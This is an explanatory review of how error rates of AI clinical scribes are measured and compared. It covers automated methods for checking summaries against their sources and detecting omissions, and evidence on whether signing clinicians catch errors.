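Other studies use units that do not convert into any of these. Fox and colleagues cite Anderson and colleagues, who reported errors in 26.3% of note elements, and Kernberg and colleagues, who reported 23.6 errors per case. Asgari and colleagues got an omission rate of 3.45% by dividing omissions by the number of sentences in the transcript, since an omission has no sentence in the note.

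The share of errors that are omissions is even harder to interpret. Suppose a scribe makes 80 omissions and 20 other errors, so omissions are 80% of the total. If an update adds 60 false statements, that share falls to 50%, even though the number of omissions hasn't changed.

Results can be much closer when studies use the same unit, such as the share of notes with an omission. Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of clinical notes created by ambient listening generative AI*, had physicians assess 356 AI-drafted notes from their own visits, and 18% contained an accidental omission. In the census, 15.4% of notes did. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the census relied on language models instead of the physicians who conducted the visits.

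### How serious an error has to be

Some studies count every error, and others count only those that could affect care. The hallucination rate in Asgari and colleagues' study falls from 1.47% of sentences to 0.65% if only major hallucinations count. In the UCSF study, only three errors could have caused permanent harm, so counting only those would have flagged at most 3 of the 100 GPT-4 summaries.

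A headline figure may not show how serious an error had to be to count. Fox and colleagues describe a scribe vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information in its notes, but counted missing information as a defect only when it was major or critical. In the census, Claude Opus 5 also discarded 7,780 possible errors that it rated unimportant, and nobody checked those ratings.

Heidi, a company that sells an ambient scribe, warns on its website that a 2% hallucination rate means little by itself, because inventing a medicine is worse than reordering a sentence. But in its published answers to the American Psychiatric Association, *APA MentalHealthIT Heidi Inquiry*, the company itself put hallucinations at under 1% of sessions, based on user feedback and reports from its own clinicians. User feedback can only reveal errors that users noticed and reported.

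### What the reviewer is told to count

Fox and colleagues tested how much their own instructions had affected the census. They drew 115 of the 565 notes, which contained 1,295 of the alleged errors. Claude Opus 5 had already judged each of these under a strict instruction, and it now judged them again under a lenient one. The notes, transcripts and settings were the same, and a software check would have stopped the run if the prompts had differed in anything other than the instruction and its closing question.

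Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject an alleged error if it was unsure or could defend the note at all. Acceptable defences included paraphrase, a standard abbreviation, a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. Under the lenient instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

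The table also includes verdicts that Fox and colleagues had saved from the census, where GPT-5.5 reviewed the same alleged errors and GPT-5.4 settled disagreements.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Alleged errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
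| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Under the lenient instruction, the share of alleged errors that Claude Opus 5 confirmed rose by 69.7 percentage points. It changed its verdict on 902 of them, always from rejected to confirmed. The average note had about one confirmed error under the census method and nearly nine under the lenient instruction.

The experiment had no independent answer key, so neither rate is the true one. The model gave only one lenient verdict per alleged error, and Fox and colleagues have not measured how much the results would vary if they repeated the whole process. But random variation is unlikely to explain 902 changes in the same direction.

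The instruction affected some kinds of error much more than others. The model could settle an allegation about a wrong dose by checking the transcript, and allegations of this kind were confirmed comparatively often under both instructions. But when the allegation was that text was under the wrong heading, the census method confirmed 4.3% and the lenient review confirmed 88.5%, presumably because it is easy to justify either excusing a misplaced sentence or asking for it to be moved.

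Error counts can also depend on where a fact must appear in the note. Fox and colleagues examined 40 alleged omissions that the census had rejected, ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A study that requires each fact to be in its proper section would have counted some of those ten as errors.

For anyone choosing a scribe, the most important result is that the instruction changed how the products compared. Under the census method, the share of alleged errors that were confirmed was about 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking. Scribe A had the lowest share under both instructions.

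In Vachhani and colleagues' test of inference, new instructions also changed the hallucination rate for the same notes, from 35.2% to 9.1%.

### Who or what reviews the notes

Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 confirmed only 8.4 percentage points more of the alleged errors than Claude Opus 5 but flagged twice as many notes, because one confirmed error is enough to flag a note and many of the extra errors were in notes that Claude Opus 5 had cleared. The census rate of 31.3% therefore depends heavily on GPT-5.5, the harsher reviewer. Using both models did not produce a rate halfway between theirs, because GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 5 in 531 of the 812 disagreements across the census.

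In the blind checks of the census, the two clinicians accepted nearly every alleged error they saw, including all 13 that the models had rejected. This suggests their standard was closer to the lenient instruction than the strict one.

The samples are too small to establish that. The 13 rejected errors came from a group of 1,697 that the models had rated important but rejected, and two of the 13 concerned the same conversation about a medicine. The results for the confirmed errors are also imprecise. The physician co-author's verdicts are consistent with anywhere from 77% to 99% of confirmed errors being genuine, and the outside clinician's with 76% to 100%. The two clinicians saw different errors, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed.

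Clinicians seem to find far fewer errors when nobody points them out. A 2026 preprint by Bergman, Liu and colleagues, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, compared one AI scribe's notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations across five countries. Fox and colleagues report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the same notes.

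The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms. Asking more clinicians may not settle which explanation is right. In a second preprint by Bergman and colleagues, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, on the same scale as kappa. That is much lower than the near-unanimity in the two small samples from the census, where most of the alleged errors had already survived a strict review.

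### The PDQI-9 rating scale

The nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) is the most common scale for rating whole notes. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), cited by Fox and colleagues, tested it on 220 emergency notes and found a correlation of 0.07 between the two raters' scores, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together exactly. The scores therefore depended more on the rater than on the note.

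Palm and colleagues, by contrast, reported high agreement with an adapted version of the scale. The two findings are compatible because the studies measured agreement differently. Palm and colleagues used an index that compares the gap between raters' scores with the gap expected if they had scored at random. Two raters who give nearly every note a 4 out of 5 get a high value on that index even if they disagree about which notes are better, but a correlation would show the disagreement. The average scores in that study were 4.25 for physicians' notes and 4.20 for AI notes, so many ratings were probably close together.

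Studies that use versions of this scale can also reach opposite conclusions. In the Veterans Affairs study led by Ashok Reddy, AI notes scored 1.23 points lower than human notes on thoroughness and 1.06 lower on organisation, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes*. Palm and colleagues' raters scored AI notes higher on both. The studies used different products and recordings, so the scale may not be the cause of the disagreement, but a total score from one study is a poor guide to another's results.

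### What information the product had

The lack of patient records in the census affected the three scribes unequally. Leaving out the invented identities and dates lowers Scribe C's rate by 12.0 percentage points and Scribe A's by only 2.9. It also changes which scribe looks worst, though the differences are too small to rank the scribes with confidence.

Connecting a scribe to the record could also introduce errors that the census could not detect, such as copying from an old list a medicine that the patient no longer takes. The error rate with the record could therefore be higher than the rate measured without it.

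The census products also received the consultations in different forms. Scribe A worked from written transcripts, while Scribes B and C had to recognise speech from audio, which may explain some of Scribe A's advantage.

### Who employs the researchers

Several of the most widely cited rates come from companies that sell scribes or related products.

| Study | Authors' employers |
|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Tortus, a scribe vendor |
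| Vachhani and colleagues | Augnito, a clinical documentation vendor |
| Palm and colleagues | Suki, whose scribe they tested, employed some; all disclosed ties to it |
| Bergman and colleagues, on 385 consultations | The vendor of the scribe they tested |
| Fox and colleagues | Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI |
| Biro and colleagues | MedStar Health and Georgetown University |
| Taylor and colleagues | University of California, Davis (lead author) |
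| Williams and colleagues | University of California, San Francisco |
| Reddy and colleagues | Veterans Health Administration and University of Washington |

Vendors have an interest in reporting low error rates for their own products, but they also publish unflattering results. Palm and colleagues found more hallucinations in their AI notes than in the physicians' notes, and Bergman and colleagues reported the 24.4% figure as well as the 6.2%. The bigger problem is that outsiders often cannot check vendors' evaluations. Fox and colleagues say that none of the vendor evaluations they cite published its full method.

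Composo has a different interest. It sells evaluation tools, so it benefits if buyers distrust existing error rates. Fox and colleagues say they used none of its commercial products in the measurements, and they released their prompts, model versions and all 618 findings. They did not name the scribes or release the notes, citing the products' terms of use. Other researchers can therefore repeat the method on another product but cannot reproduce the figures for Scribes A, B and C.

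### What a rate needs before it can be compared

The safest way to compare two products is to give both the same consultations and have the same reviewers check the notes under the same instructions. If a buyer has only published rates, each one should come with:

- the unit it counts, the total it divides by and the average length of a note
- the kinds of error the reviewers looked for, and how they searched
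- how serious an error had to be to count
- the reviewers' exact instructions, including the rules on inference and on facts under the wrong heading
- who or what reviewed the notes, whether they had the full source and how well they agreed
- whether the product worked from audio or text, and whether it had the patient's record
- the product's version and the date of the test
- the number of consultations and the margin of error
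- who employed the researchers

A list of error types helps only if it also shows which types the reviewers did not look for. Fox and colleagues did not look for biased language or for errors in drug and code terminology, so their results do not show whether the notes contained any. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the REDI-ADS checklist, from a review of 52 studies in *The Lancet Digital Health*, requires an explicit classification of errors before a scribe goes into use. A shared classification would make reports easier to compare, but reviewers using the same categories with different instructions could still produce very different rates.

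Small tests often cannot distinguish two products, even when both are tested the same way. The re-review experiment found a rate of 27.8% in 115 notes, with a margin of error from 20.5% to 36.6%, and Fox and colleagues warn that a test of that size would not distinguish products ten percentage points apart. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 290 independent notes from each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 30%.

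## Automated checks of a summary against its source

Checking summaries by hand takes a long time. For *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had 25 clinicians compare 13,290 statements about 100 hospital patients with the patients' notes. Three clinicians judged each statement, and the reviews took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict. A hospital that discharges a thousand patients a week can't check every summary this way, so researchers have tried to automate the checks.

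### Checking each claim in the summary

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built, checks a hospital course in three steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims and rewrites each one as a simple sentence.
2. A search program retrieves the facts in the patient's notes that are most relevant to each claim. The system has already split the notes into facts in the same way, and it searches by meaning as well as by exact words.
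3. An LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, reads the claim alongside the retrieved facts and gives a verdict.

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), a description of the study's data, defines three possible verdicts. A claim is "supported" if the record fully backs it, "not supported" if the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record does not mention it. Distortions should therefore fall mainly under "not supported" and fabrications under "not addressed". But a clinician's summary can contain something true that nobody had written down before, and the judge would label that "not addressed" too.

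One of the test patients was a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the AI's summary of his stay into 30 claims and found support for 27. One of the other three was that doctors had put in a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, he needed the tube for a procedure, and it came out soon after he returned to intensive care. Someone who searched the record for "intubated" would have found several matches and might have accepted the claim.

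The judge also rejected a claim that the man had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the retrieved facts did not mention it. A true claim can look unsupported in this way if the search misses the evidence for it in the record. The number of facts retrieved affected VeriFact's agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts per claim, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

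Splitting a summary into claims can also introduce errors. One AI summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then said they showed no sign of three conditions, one of which was an infection around the eye. The model that split the summary turned part of this into a claim that the heart ultrasound had ruled out the infection, which a heart ultrasound cannot do.

HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that in the final version of the study, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements, while the highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. This does not show that VeriFact is better than a clinician, because the researchers compared clinicians with each other but compared VeriFact with the majority verdict of three clinicians, and a majority makes fewer mistakes than one person. If each clinician were right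 94% of the time and made mistakes independently, two clinicians would agree on about 89% of statements, but one clinician would match the majority of three others on about 93%. On these assumptions, VeriFact performs about as well as one more clinician would.

High overall agreement can also hide poor performance on errors, because most claims in an AI summary are supported, and supported claims are easier to judge. In the 2025 version of the study, clinicians agreed only about a third of the time on claims that at least one of them had labelled "not supported". Agreement was low partly because these claims were selected for having an objection, but the clinicians' verdicts are still a less reliable standard for errors than for supported claims.

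VeriFact did worse on clinician-written summaries. When Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts into one, it agreed with clinicians' verdicts on 79.2% of the claims in those summaries. The clinicians who wrote them had known things that were not in the available notes. Chung and colleagues expect the same problem when a clinician edits an AI draft, because every true addition from memory looks unsupported. A hospital would therefore get more reliable results by running the check before editing begins. Like any check against the record, VeriFact can also accept an old mistake that someone later corrected.

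Having an automated judge rate the whole summary is quicker. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a judge that scored summaries on a nine-item scale in 22 seconds each, compared with about ten minutes for physicians, and its scores agreed closely with theirs. But an overall score doesn't show a clinician which sentence to correct.

### False alarms in Duke's pilot

At Duke, Gao and colleagues checked the hospital's own tool, Scout, by running a modified version of VeriFact, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, on its output for 70 tasks. VeriFact flagged 51 claims, 27 as hallucinations and 24 as inaccuracies, and flagged none in 47 of the 70 outputs. The researchers then checked all 187 claims in five outputs by hand.

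| Judge's verdict | Claims | What the manual check found |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | The chart supported all 170 |
| Unsupported | 17 | The chart supported 11; two were correct but lacked a proper citation; four had other faults, such as relying on outdated information |

Nearly two-thirds of the flags were therefore false alarms, even though the judge wrongly flagged only 11 of the 181 claims that the chart supported (6%). This happened because very few claims were unsupported. If a hospital improves its summary tool but keeps the same judge, an even larger share of the flags will be false, and clinicians will have less reason to take them seriously.

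The five outputs are a small and atypical sample, with a third of all the flags in the 70 outputs, so the judge may do better or worse on the rest. Its errors in the sample were in the safer direction, since it approved no false claims, but 170 claims from five patients are too few to rule out an occasional miss.

Some false alarms occurred because the judge missed chart evidence that Scout had correctly cited. In others, the judge marked Scout's wording as inaccurate when the underlying statement was correct. It also flagged missing information that was irrelevant to the user's question.

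*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. The researchers work for Careology, whose app lets cancer patients record symptoms, medicines and other information for their clinicians. An LLM judge rated 103 AI summaries of this information and gave some of them very low scores for completeness. When the researchers read those summaries, they found that it had marked them down mainly because the patient's name did not appear after the first sentence.

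### Why the same approach misses omissions

Claim checking examines only what the summary says, so it can't detect an omission, such as a missing penicillin allergy. An alternative is to give an LLM judge the source and the note and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a corrected note and a copy with one planted error. The error was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

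The judge scored each note separately. The researchers then calculated how well the scores distinguished the two versions:

Paired score = (pairs in which the flawed note scored lower + half of the ties) ÷ all pairs

A judge that cannot tell the notes apart scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether it checked for omissions as well as unsupported statements, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether it answered once or eight times. Paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

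Even these scores overstate how useful the judges would be in a hospital, which has to decide whether to flag a single note without a perfect copy to compare it with. The two yes-or-no judges that looked for missing information flagged just over 40% of notes with an omission and 32% of complete notes. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

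Omissions are probably harder for the judge to catch because they leave nothing in the note to check. If a note contains an invented aspirin allergy, the judge can search the transcript for it. If the note leaves out a real allergy, the judge has to check for allergies without a prompt. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test outside medicine in which models were given an original document and an edited version. The models were good at finding insertions but much worse at finding deletions. They improved when the researchers marked each deletion, but a hospital could only do that if it already knew what was missing.

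Changing the wording of the instructions helped little. The researchers' company, Composo, uses a judge in its own product, and that judge's instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line did not improve detection of omissions. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of the complete notes.

The choice of model matters more for single notes. Fox and colleagues gave two of the eight sets of instructions to a Gemini model. With one set, the model detected about 20% of notes with an omission and flagged fewer than 4% of complete ones. It still did much worse on omissions, where its better paired score was 0.68, than on added or altered content, where both scores were at least 0.95.

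### Checking the source's facts against the note

To find omissions, the software takes facts from the source and looks for them in the note, rather than checking the note's claims against the source. This replaces the general question of whether anything is missing with specific ones, such as whether the note records the penicillin allergy.

Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that does this in four steps:

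1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes facts that are duplicated or lack support in the transcript, and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge checks whether each remaining fact is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

The pipeline detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission, and 39.7% of those where the missing fact was critical. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes.

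The last step matters because an average would hide a single missing fact. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so no cut-off separates the two groups well. In one comparison that used the same verdicts and allowed the same number of false alarms, a cut-off based on the average detected 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%.

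The second method puts the whole procedure into a single request to a model, which acts as the judge. Fox and colleagues had used software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. The best prompt told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. It worked poorly at first because the judge had too little room to reason before answering. With more room, and with a rule that flags any note scoring below ten out of ten in at least two of three runs, it detected 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

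The single request costs about $0.05 per note and the pipeline costs $0.45, but the single request produces only a score. A clinician who receives a nine out of ten still has to find the problem. The pipeline identifies the missing fact and its severity, so the clinician can check it in seconds.

Most of the pipeline's gain on omissions came from giving a separate verdict on each fact, rather than from the list of facts alone. When Fox and colleagues added the pipeline's list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, the judge's paired score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A version of the pipeline that judged each fact separately reached 0.79.

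The benchmark may favour the pipeline, because the researchers built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, as the pipeline does. They offer some evidence against this. A simpler method that also lists facts, but uses different prompts, had a similar paired score. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. This review is limited evidence, because the physician was a co-author and the sample was small.

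The pipeline is poor at detecting added or altered content, because an invented drug, for example, does not remove any fact from the note. A hospital would therefore need a claim checker as well. Both the pipeline and the single request nearly always fail to detect that a fact is missing from its proper place if it still appears elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 such notes in the benchmark, the pipeline detected none and the single request detected four.

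### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

In the census of three commercial scribes, 15.4% of the notes had a confirmed omission. At that rate, 154 of every 1,000 notes would have one. If the pipeline performed as it did on the benchmark, it would catch about 38 of the 154, miss 116, and raise about 23 false alarms. A clinician who checked all 61 flags would find a real omission in most of them. But 116 of the 939 unflagged notes, or about 12%, would also have an omission, so a note that passes the check is only slightly less likely to have one than an unchecked note.

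Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 real notes from the census, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error. Both methods caught a larger share of omissions than on the benchmark, but they also raised false alarms much more often. The table applies the benchmark rates and the real-note rates to the same 1,000 notes.

| Method and source of the rates | Omissions caught | Omissions missed | False alarms |
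|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark | 38 | 116 | 23 |
| Single request, benchmark | 57 | 97 | 53 |
| Pipeline, real notes | 80 | 74 | 190 |
| Single request, real notes | 131 | 23 | 374 |
| Single request, real notes, new threshold | 50 | 104 | 44 |

The complete notes in the benchmark contained nearly every fact on the researchers' lists, but real notes leave out many facts, some for good reason. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Some of the false alarms may also have been genuine omissions that the census missed. When the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it identified the same missing fact as the census in 34 of 45 cases, based on a rough comparison of the wording.

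A stricter threshold lowered the single request's false alarm rate to 5.2%, but its detection rate fell to 32.2%. The researchers chose that threshold using the same notes they used to measure the result, so it may do worse on new ones. They did not adjust the pipeline, so its performance on real notes at an acceptable false alarm rate is unknown. A hospital that buys a checker will need to set thresholds on a sample of its own notes rather than rely on those from a benchmark.

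### Learning from past summaries which facts belong

A consultation has a few dozen important facts, but the notes from a hospital stay run to hundreds of sentences. Having a language model judge the importance of every sentence for each new summary is expensive. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues released in 2026, avoids most of that expense by learning from summaries that clinicians have already written.

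The system uses two functions. Salience is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a clinician would include a sentence's content in the summary, given the rest of the record. Coverage describes how well the AI summary represents the sentence: 0 if the content is absent, 1 if the sentence supports something in the summary but adds a detail, and 2 if the summary states the same fact. OmitEHR then combines them:

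Possible omissions = sentences among the 100 with the highest salience whose coverage is 0

Suppose one note records a small nodule in the left lung on a CT scan, and another records that the patient asked for a vegetarian meal. The nodule might have a salience of 0.9 and the meal request 0.02. Only the nodule would be among the top 100, so OmitEHR would list it as a possible omission if the summary did not mention it.

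Lin and colleagues trained the salience function on the 5,000 admissions they had assembled, except for some they set aside for testing. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences with the hospital course a clinician had written for that stay. It classified 5.9% of the sentences as stating a fact in the hospital course, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. They then trained a much smaller model to predict which sentences fell into the first two groups. It did this slightly better than GPT-5-mini did when asked to predict what a physician would include.

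Only the 100 coverage checks need a language model, and their number does not grow with the length of the record. Checking one summary took 17.7 to 19.5 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, depending on the model. Having a language model judge the salience of every sentence cost about six times as much.

For the main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hospital courses for 25 admissions. OmitEHR listed possible omissions, as did a system that used a language model for both functions. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten from each list without knowing which system had produced them.

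| Omissions confirmed per summary, out of ten | OmitEHR | Language model for both functions |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR was clearly better, but how many real omissions it found depends on whether one clinician's opinion is enough. For about four in ten of its suggestions, neither clinician confirmed an omission, and for nearly three in ten more, only one did. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation with each suggestion, which may have influenced them. Lin and colleagues did not include any sentences that were clearly not omissions, so they can't tell how often the clinicians would have accepted a bad suggestion.

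The test also does not show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because nobody read the full records to look for them. It probably missed some, since the top 100 sentences contained only about half of the salient sentences in an average record, though some of the others may have repeated the same facts. OmitEHR can also miss an omitted detail. If a summary mentions a blood thinner but not its dose, the record's sentence giving the dose has a coverage of 1, so OmitEHR does not list it.

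A system trained on clinicians' summaries also learns that whatever they habitually leave out does not matter. Clinicians often fail to record the psychological and social problems that patients raise, so the system might not notice when an AI summary omits them.

### Choosing how many errors to let through

Any checker that produces scores needs a threshold for raising a flag. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, offer a way to choose the threshold according to how much risk a hospital will accept. The hospital collects a sample of its own documents with errors already labelled and sets a limit on missed errors, such as 15%. The method then finds thresholds that keep missed errors below that limit.

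For unsupported statements, a judge rates each sentence of the summary five times, and CARE averages the ratings into a support score from 0 to 1. It flags every sentence at or below a threshold. The threshold should be as low as possible, so that clinicians have fewer flags to review, as long as it meets this condition:

(sample documents with at least one missed error + 1) ÷ (all sample documents + 1) ≤ 15%

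With 350 sample documents and a 15% limit, up to 51 documents may contain a missed error. The calculation adds one to both numbers, as if the next document also contained a missed error, which makes the rule slightly cautious. The result is 52 ÷ 351, or 14.8%, and one more missed document would raise it to 15.1%. If new documents resemble the sample, the chance that one contains an unflagged false statement will be at most 15% on average.

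To flag omissions, CARE shows the clinician a source sentence only if it passes two thresholds, one for importance and one for how likely it is to be missing from the summary. CARE tests the thresholds in pairs, because a second threshold added afterwards would hide some omissions that passed the first. It starts with a pair that shows the clinician everything and moves to stricter pairs in a fixed order. It stops at the first pair for which the test can't establish, with 95% confidence, that on average no more than 15% of a document's omissions stay hidden. From the pairs that passed, it chooses the one that gives clinicians the least to read.

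A hospital needs at least 19 labelled documents, none with a hidden omission, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate of hidden omissions is below 15%. If the rate were 15%, the chance of finding none in 18 documents would be 0.85^18, or 5.4%, which is above the 5% limit. With 19 documents it falls to 4.6%.

Bedi and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of summary, including these four clinical ones. In all five, missed errors stayed within the 15% limit on average, but keeping omissions within that limit could require a lot of reading.

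| Type of summary | Source sentences shown to the clinician | Labelled omissions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology conclusions | 2 of 8 (26%) | 90.4% |
| Visit notes from conversations | 15 of 52 (29%) | 88.7% |
| Hospital courses | 71 of 115 (62%) | 89.5% |
| Discharge summaries | 236 of 359 (66%) | 90.9% |

For a discharge summary, the clinician would have to read about two-thirds of the source, which removes much of the reason for having a summary. OmitEHR showed only ten sentences in its clinical test, but it offers no guarantee about what it missed. Flags for unsupported statements were easier to manage, covering 8% to 24% of summary sentences and catching 83% to 95% of the labelled errors.

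The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels, which came from GPT-5. On 46 documents that clinicians also labelled, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered hallucinated. The guarantee is also an average over all documents, so CARE could miss more errors for some groups of patients, such as those with rare diseases, and still meet the limit. It holds only while new documents resemble the sample, so a hospital that changes its summary model or starts using the tool in another specialty should label new examples and reset the thresholds.

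In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0% when clinicians had CARE's flags, and the reviews took no longer. But the share that clinicians themselves detected rose only to 60.3%. The 79.0% presumably includes omissions that CARE flagged but clinicians did not report.

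## Whether the clinician who signs catches the errors

Automated checks still miss most omissions unless they also raise many false alarms, so hospitals depend mainly on the clinician who signs the draft. The argument for relying on that signature has five premises:

1. The signer reads the whole draft.
2. The signer knows what the source contains, or can consult it.
3. The signer notices the errors.
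4. The signer corrects them.
5. Nobody relies on the text before then.

Even if each step of the review usually works, many errors can get through. Suppose a doctor reads 90% of her drafts in full, knows the relevant part of the source for 90% of the errors in them, notices two-thirds of those errors and properly corrects 95% of the ones she notices. If these chances are independent, she removes 0.90 × 0.90 × 2/3 × 0.95, or 51%, of the errors, and about half reach the record. These numbers are illustrative, but the evidence suggests that noticing errors is the weakest step.

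### Reading the whole draft

A doctor can read a visit note of about 30 sentences in a minute or two, and she has good reason to, because her signature makes her answerable for the content. Many clinicians do more than skim. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes them turning dense paragraphs into lists, moving surgical history under the right heading, and revising names, doses and details of tests.

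Some hospitals also record that the clinician reviewed the note. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that scribe notes in Stanford's emergency department had a section documenting this review. Such a record doesn't show how carefully the clinician checked the note.

Edits are only slightly better evidence than a signature that a doctor checked the note. She can rewrite the plan without reading the history, and if she changes nothing, the draft may have been perfect or she may not have read it. In their scribe pilot, Taylor and colleagues analysed a vendor's figure for the percentage of note content that physicians edited. Such a figure can show that a product needs a lot of rewriting, but not whether anyone read the rest of the note.

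Clinicians may also read less thoroughly as they get used to a tool. One physician interviewed for *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* said of AI output in general, "I simply wouldn’t check it anymore".

### Knowing or consulting the source

The best reason to rely on a doctor's review is that she was at the consultation and knows things the recording lacks, such as how a lump felt. Her memory is less dependable for small details, such as whether the pain lasted two hours or two days, especially if she signs the note at the end of a busy clinic. A transcript can show which is right, but she will check it only if she already doubts the draft.

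The clinician who signs a hospital course narrative may have been present for only part of the stay. April Liang, a Stanford hospital physician, helped study MedAgentBrief, an in-house AI tool that drafts these narratives. In Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), she says the drafts were especially helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but was something the family doctor needed to know about. Liang says the tool pointed out things she was not fully aware of. If it had left them out, she would have been unlikely to notice the omission from memory.

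MedAgentBrief makes it easier to consult the source notes. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the tool writes a first draft from the admission note and the final progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with the note it came from. Finally, it checks for unsupported claims and links each tag to the full note.

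### Noticing the errors

The most encouraging evidence is that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a result cited in *For the record*, a review of scribe technology. However, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying evidence from older speech recognition directly to today's scribes. A language model's mistakes usually fit the text around them, unlike misheard words, which often make a sentence read strangely.

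Biro, Handley and colleagues, who also audited two commercial scribes, tested error detection directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

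- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that dismissed diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a child's stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-written drafts, four of which contained errors. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

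Biro and colleagues classed each error as an objective inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught both kinds about equally often. The experiment had only four errors and 20 physicians, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference and is weak evidence against the view, also found in *For the record*, that omissions are harder to spot.

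The experiment may also be a poor guide to how well doctors check their own visit notes. Errors may have been harder to catch because the physicians had no consultation to remember, and comparing a reply with the patient's message would not reveal that the vaccination advice was out of date. But messages are usually shorter than visit notes, and the physicians had been asked to review them, which may have made errors easier to catch.

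Physicians may have missed so many errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

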